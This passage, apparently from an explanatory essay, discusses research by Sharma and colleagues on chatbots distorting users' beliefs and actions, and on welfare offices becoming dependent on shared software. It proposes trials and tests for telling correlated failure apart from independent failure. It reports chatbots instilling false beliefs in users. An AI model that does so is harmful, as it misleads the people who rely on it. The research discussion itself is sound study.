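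In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback, the rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

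The study's definition leaves out much of the benefits example. It would cover Ana's caseworker, who believed something false about Ana, but not Ana, who knew the truth and acted on it by appealing. The definition excludes people who see clearly and act well, even when things still go against them. National dependence would also fall outside it, and Sharma and colleagues leave such harms to future research.

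### Evidence that would link the levels

Even perfect data on individuals would not be enough to determine whether their losses add up. Suppose tests show that each of 1,000 benefits offices has a 10% chance of being unable to function when its software next fails.

If the offices' weaknesses are unrelated: about 100 offices are helpless, and 900 can take on their claims.

If all 1,000 offices share one supplier and one training policy, there is a 90% chance that none is helpless and a 10% chance that all are.

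Both countries average 100 helpless offices, and a researcher who tested one office at a time would report the same 10% risk in each. But only the second country could have nobody able to help. To tell the two countries apart, researchers would need to know whether offices fail together.

A ministry could find out by switching the software off for a week in a random sample of offices, with emergency payments ready. It should then compare results by supplier, years of use and whether anyone had assessed claims before the software was introduced. It could estimate how long recovery might take by counting the people who can still teach assessment. Tribunals could decide a sample of appeals before seeing the software's recommendation. If they overturned far more refusals that way, it would mean the appeals system was no longer an independent check.

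For chatbots, Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomised trials, and analysis of the same user's conversations over several sessions to show whether effects on one person build up over time. They argue that small distortions compound, because someone who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances shaped by it, but they could not test this with only single transcripts.

Testing for effects on institutions, rather than individuals, needs a different comparison. Researchers could give the same claims to caseworkers with and without the software. Random disagreements would mostly cancel out across a country. But if the assisted caseworkers consistently refused more people with irregular earnings, for example, the software would be changing welfare policy, even if each caseworker felt in full control of their decisions.
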